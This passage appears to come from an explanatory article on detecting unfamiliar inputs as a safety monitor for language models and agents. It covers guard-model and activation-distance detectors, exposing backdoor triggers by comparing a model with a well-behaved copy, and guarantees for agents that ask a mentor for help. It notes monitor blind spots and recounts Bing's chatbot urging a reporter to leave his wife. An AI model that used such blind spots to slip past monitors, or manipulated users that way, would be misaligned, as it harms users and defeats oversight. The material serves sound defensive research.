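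The improvement is also little more than a looser threshold achieves. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the guard model alone averaged 44.1%, nearly as high as the combined monitor at 1%. Larger models gave mixed results. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and both extra scores slightly outperformed a guard model about 20 times its size, but on the largest Gemma model, adding both scores raised the average only from 40.4% to 40.8%. Feng and colleagues suspect that poor training settings caused this small gain.

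The failures involving tools and code are the most worrying because they resemble what an AI agent does when it acts on a computer. In one example, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a function that calculates mortgage payments. Only a few tokens are odd, so the average perplexity hardly changes. The activations have a different weakness, which is that on familiar conversations they lie mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe, and a model trained to make that distinction may discard other distinctions. The CoinRun agent's internal numbers omitted the coin for much the same reason.

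Even so, the guard model's activations worked better than those of the original pretrained model, which raised the average only to 39.4%. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that conflicts with this result. That work found that pretrained models are often better at detecting unfamiliar text because fine-tuning breaks up their tidy clusters of topics. Both findings could be right, since pretrained activations may be better at detecting new topics, while Feng and colleagues were looking for bad behaviour, often on familiar topics.

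### Harmless but unfamiliar

Feng and colleagues also translated safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. With perplexity added, the monitor flagged 10.9%, and with activation distance it flagged 98.4%. When they added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the distance, the rate fell to 7.6% and average detection did not drop.

This is an easy way to remove false alarms, but it changes only the detector, so the assistant is no better at Swahili than before. If a developer checks its behaviour in 20 Swahili conversations and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The developer would have to test the assistant far more thoroughly in Swahili before treating the language as part of its tested behaviour.

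Differences in style and language can also make a detector look better than it is. Ganguly and colleagues fitted a detector to about 40,000 safe instructions, using three models that turn text into lists of numbers. On six collections of toxic text, one version had AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.99. But the safe examples were instructions to an assistant, and much of the toxic text came from online comments and social media, so the detector may partly have been separating kinds of writing rather than harmful text from safe text. Similarly, high scores on harmful text in 14 languages don't show that harmless text in those languages would pass.

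The method is fast enough for live use. Ganguly and colleagues ran it every 20 tokens while a model was writing, which added about 6% or less to the running time. An alarm could therefore interrupt an answer before the user has seen all of it.

### Comparing a model with a well-behaved copy

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) use a method that closely resembles the forum proposal. They want to find behaviour that appears only under narrow conditions, such as when a prompt contains a secret trigger phrase. They train a publicly available model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on a small set of harmless text, then run both models on new prompts and measure how much their activations differ.

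The copy learns how the suspect model handles ordinary text but not the hidden behaviour, because the harmless text never triggers it. A prompt that does trigger it therefore leaves a large residual, much as the view through the emergency exit does for the factory robot's autoencoder. Haselhorst and colleagues report that the method reliably exposed hidden behaviour in their own models and in other developers' models.

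Prompts with a similar meaning to the trigger also leave large residuals, so a tester can get a warning without guessing the exact phrase. This is more encouraging than the LessWrong commenter's view that there was little hope of finding an arbitrary backdoor before seeing its trigger. Unlike a general compressor, the method measures whether the model is processing a prompt in an unusual way, so it can flag a prompt made of ordinary words.

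### What takes over after an alarm?

When a check raises an alarm, a car can brake and an aircraft can circle, but no conventional program can take over a legal argument or a half-finished software project from a language model. The model's developer has four main options: refuse the request, end the session, switch to a narrower model or ask a person.

In *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, the commenter who proposed the check said that Bing Chat already worked this way. Ending a conversation resembles a controlled stop, but a chatbot can do it because of a length limit, a forbidden topic or a safety classifier, none of which measures how familiar the input is. The same month, a reporter described how Bing's chatbot had told him to leave his wife, so whatever safeguards it had did not end that conversation in time.

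Feng and colleagues based their tests of controlling behaviour on that incident. In those tests, the users' messages were familiar and only the assistant's final reply was unusual. A detector that scored only incoming messages would have had nothing to flag, so a chatbot's detector must also score replies before the user sees them. The guard model alone caught 82.7% of these failures, which suggests that an ordinary safety classifier would have been the more useful safeguard for Bing Chat.

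Refusing is usually safe in a conversation, but not when someone asks how to stop heavy bleeding. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files can leave them split between the old location and the new one. A better fallback might be to restrict what the agent can do. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should, sorts 541 software tools into 246 that look things up, 119 that verify things and 176 that commit to a change, such as sending an email or deleting a file. After an alarm, an agent could keep using the first two groups but need a person's approval to use the third.

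A narrower model can take over a well-defined part of the work, such as looking up an order. But if it was trained on the same text as the main model, it may fail on the same inputs, just as a fallback controller may fail if it relies on the same blinded camera as the main controller.

An agent could also decide for itself when to stop. Plaut and colleagues told agents they could quit and should do so if they could not rule out harm. This raised safety by 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. But agents do not always react to surprises. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, hid complete solutions to tasks where agents would come across them. On one benchmark, agents found the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50% of cases. Agents may react differently to dangerous surprises than to helpful ones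 like these, but the result is still a reason to keep a separate detector.

### A guarantee for agents that ask for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, under certain conditions, an agent that asks a mentor about unfamiliar inputs can avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor does. They define catastrophe as any harm that cannot be repaired.

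At each step the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who then shows it what to do. The agent's performance is its chance of getting through every step without a catastrophe. This is the product of its chances at each step, so small risks compound. An agent that is 99.999% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 100,000 steps, while a mentor who is 99.9999% safe has a 90% chance. The regret is the difference between these two chances, here about 0.54.

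The proof needs two main assumptions. The first, local generalisation, is that advice for one input remains nearly as good for similar inputs:

|*μ*(*x*, *π*(*x*)) − *μ*(*x*, *π*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* · ‖*x* − *x*′‖

Here *μ*(*x*, *a*) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action *a* on input *x*, and *π*(*x*) is the mentor's action. The constant *L* limits how quickly advice gets worse with distance. The second assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic.

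Without the second assumption, the task is impossible in the worst case. If a line is divided into many short sections, and the right action in one section reveals nothing about the next, an agent that rarely asks the mentor for advice has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess may carry only a small risk, but over enough steps a catastrophe becomes almost certain, even if the mentor would never cause one.

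When both assumptions hold, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might have, and usually follows a policy chosen at random according to these weights.
2. It asks the mentor at random on a small share of steps and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer.
3. It also asks whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take.

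The weights limit how often the agent makes a mistake, and the distance rule limits how dangerous each mistake can be. As the number of steps *T* grows, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks approach zero.

The bounds on regret and on the number of questions both depend heavily on *n*, the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret bound shrinks like *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)), and the bound on questions grows like *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)). The table treats these terms as exact to give a sense of scale.

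| Dimensions | Share of the first million steps with a question | Steps until the regret bound is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10^6 |
| 10 | 72% | 10^42 |
| 100 | 97% | 10^402 |

These are worst-case limits, and a real agent might need to ask far fewer questions. But the lists of numbers that represent text often have around a thousand dimensions, so the theorem gives no useful limit on how often a language model would have to ask. The agent in the proof also starts with no knowledge, unlike a trained language model.

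*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also do useful work in a world where some actions can't be undone. The agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, and the agent asks for help less and less often. The dependence on dimension is again exponential.

Both guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so they are only as good as the mentor's judgement. They also assume that the mentor answers before the agent has to act. A person supervising hundreds of agents may not answer in time, as Waymo's operators found during the San Francisco blackout.

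Local generalisation is a demanding assumption for language. "Delete the old backups" and "Do not delete the old backups" differ by two words but call for opposite actions. The theorem requires only a representation of inputs that places such cases far enough apart, and one suggested distance is the score from an out-of-distribution detector. If that detector gives the two instructions nearly the same score, the agent will not ask which one it received.
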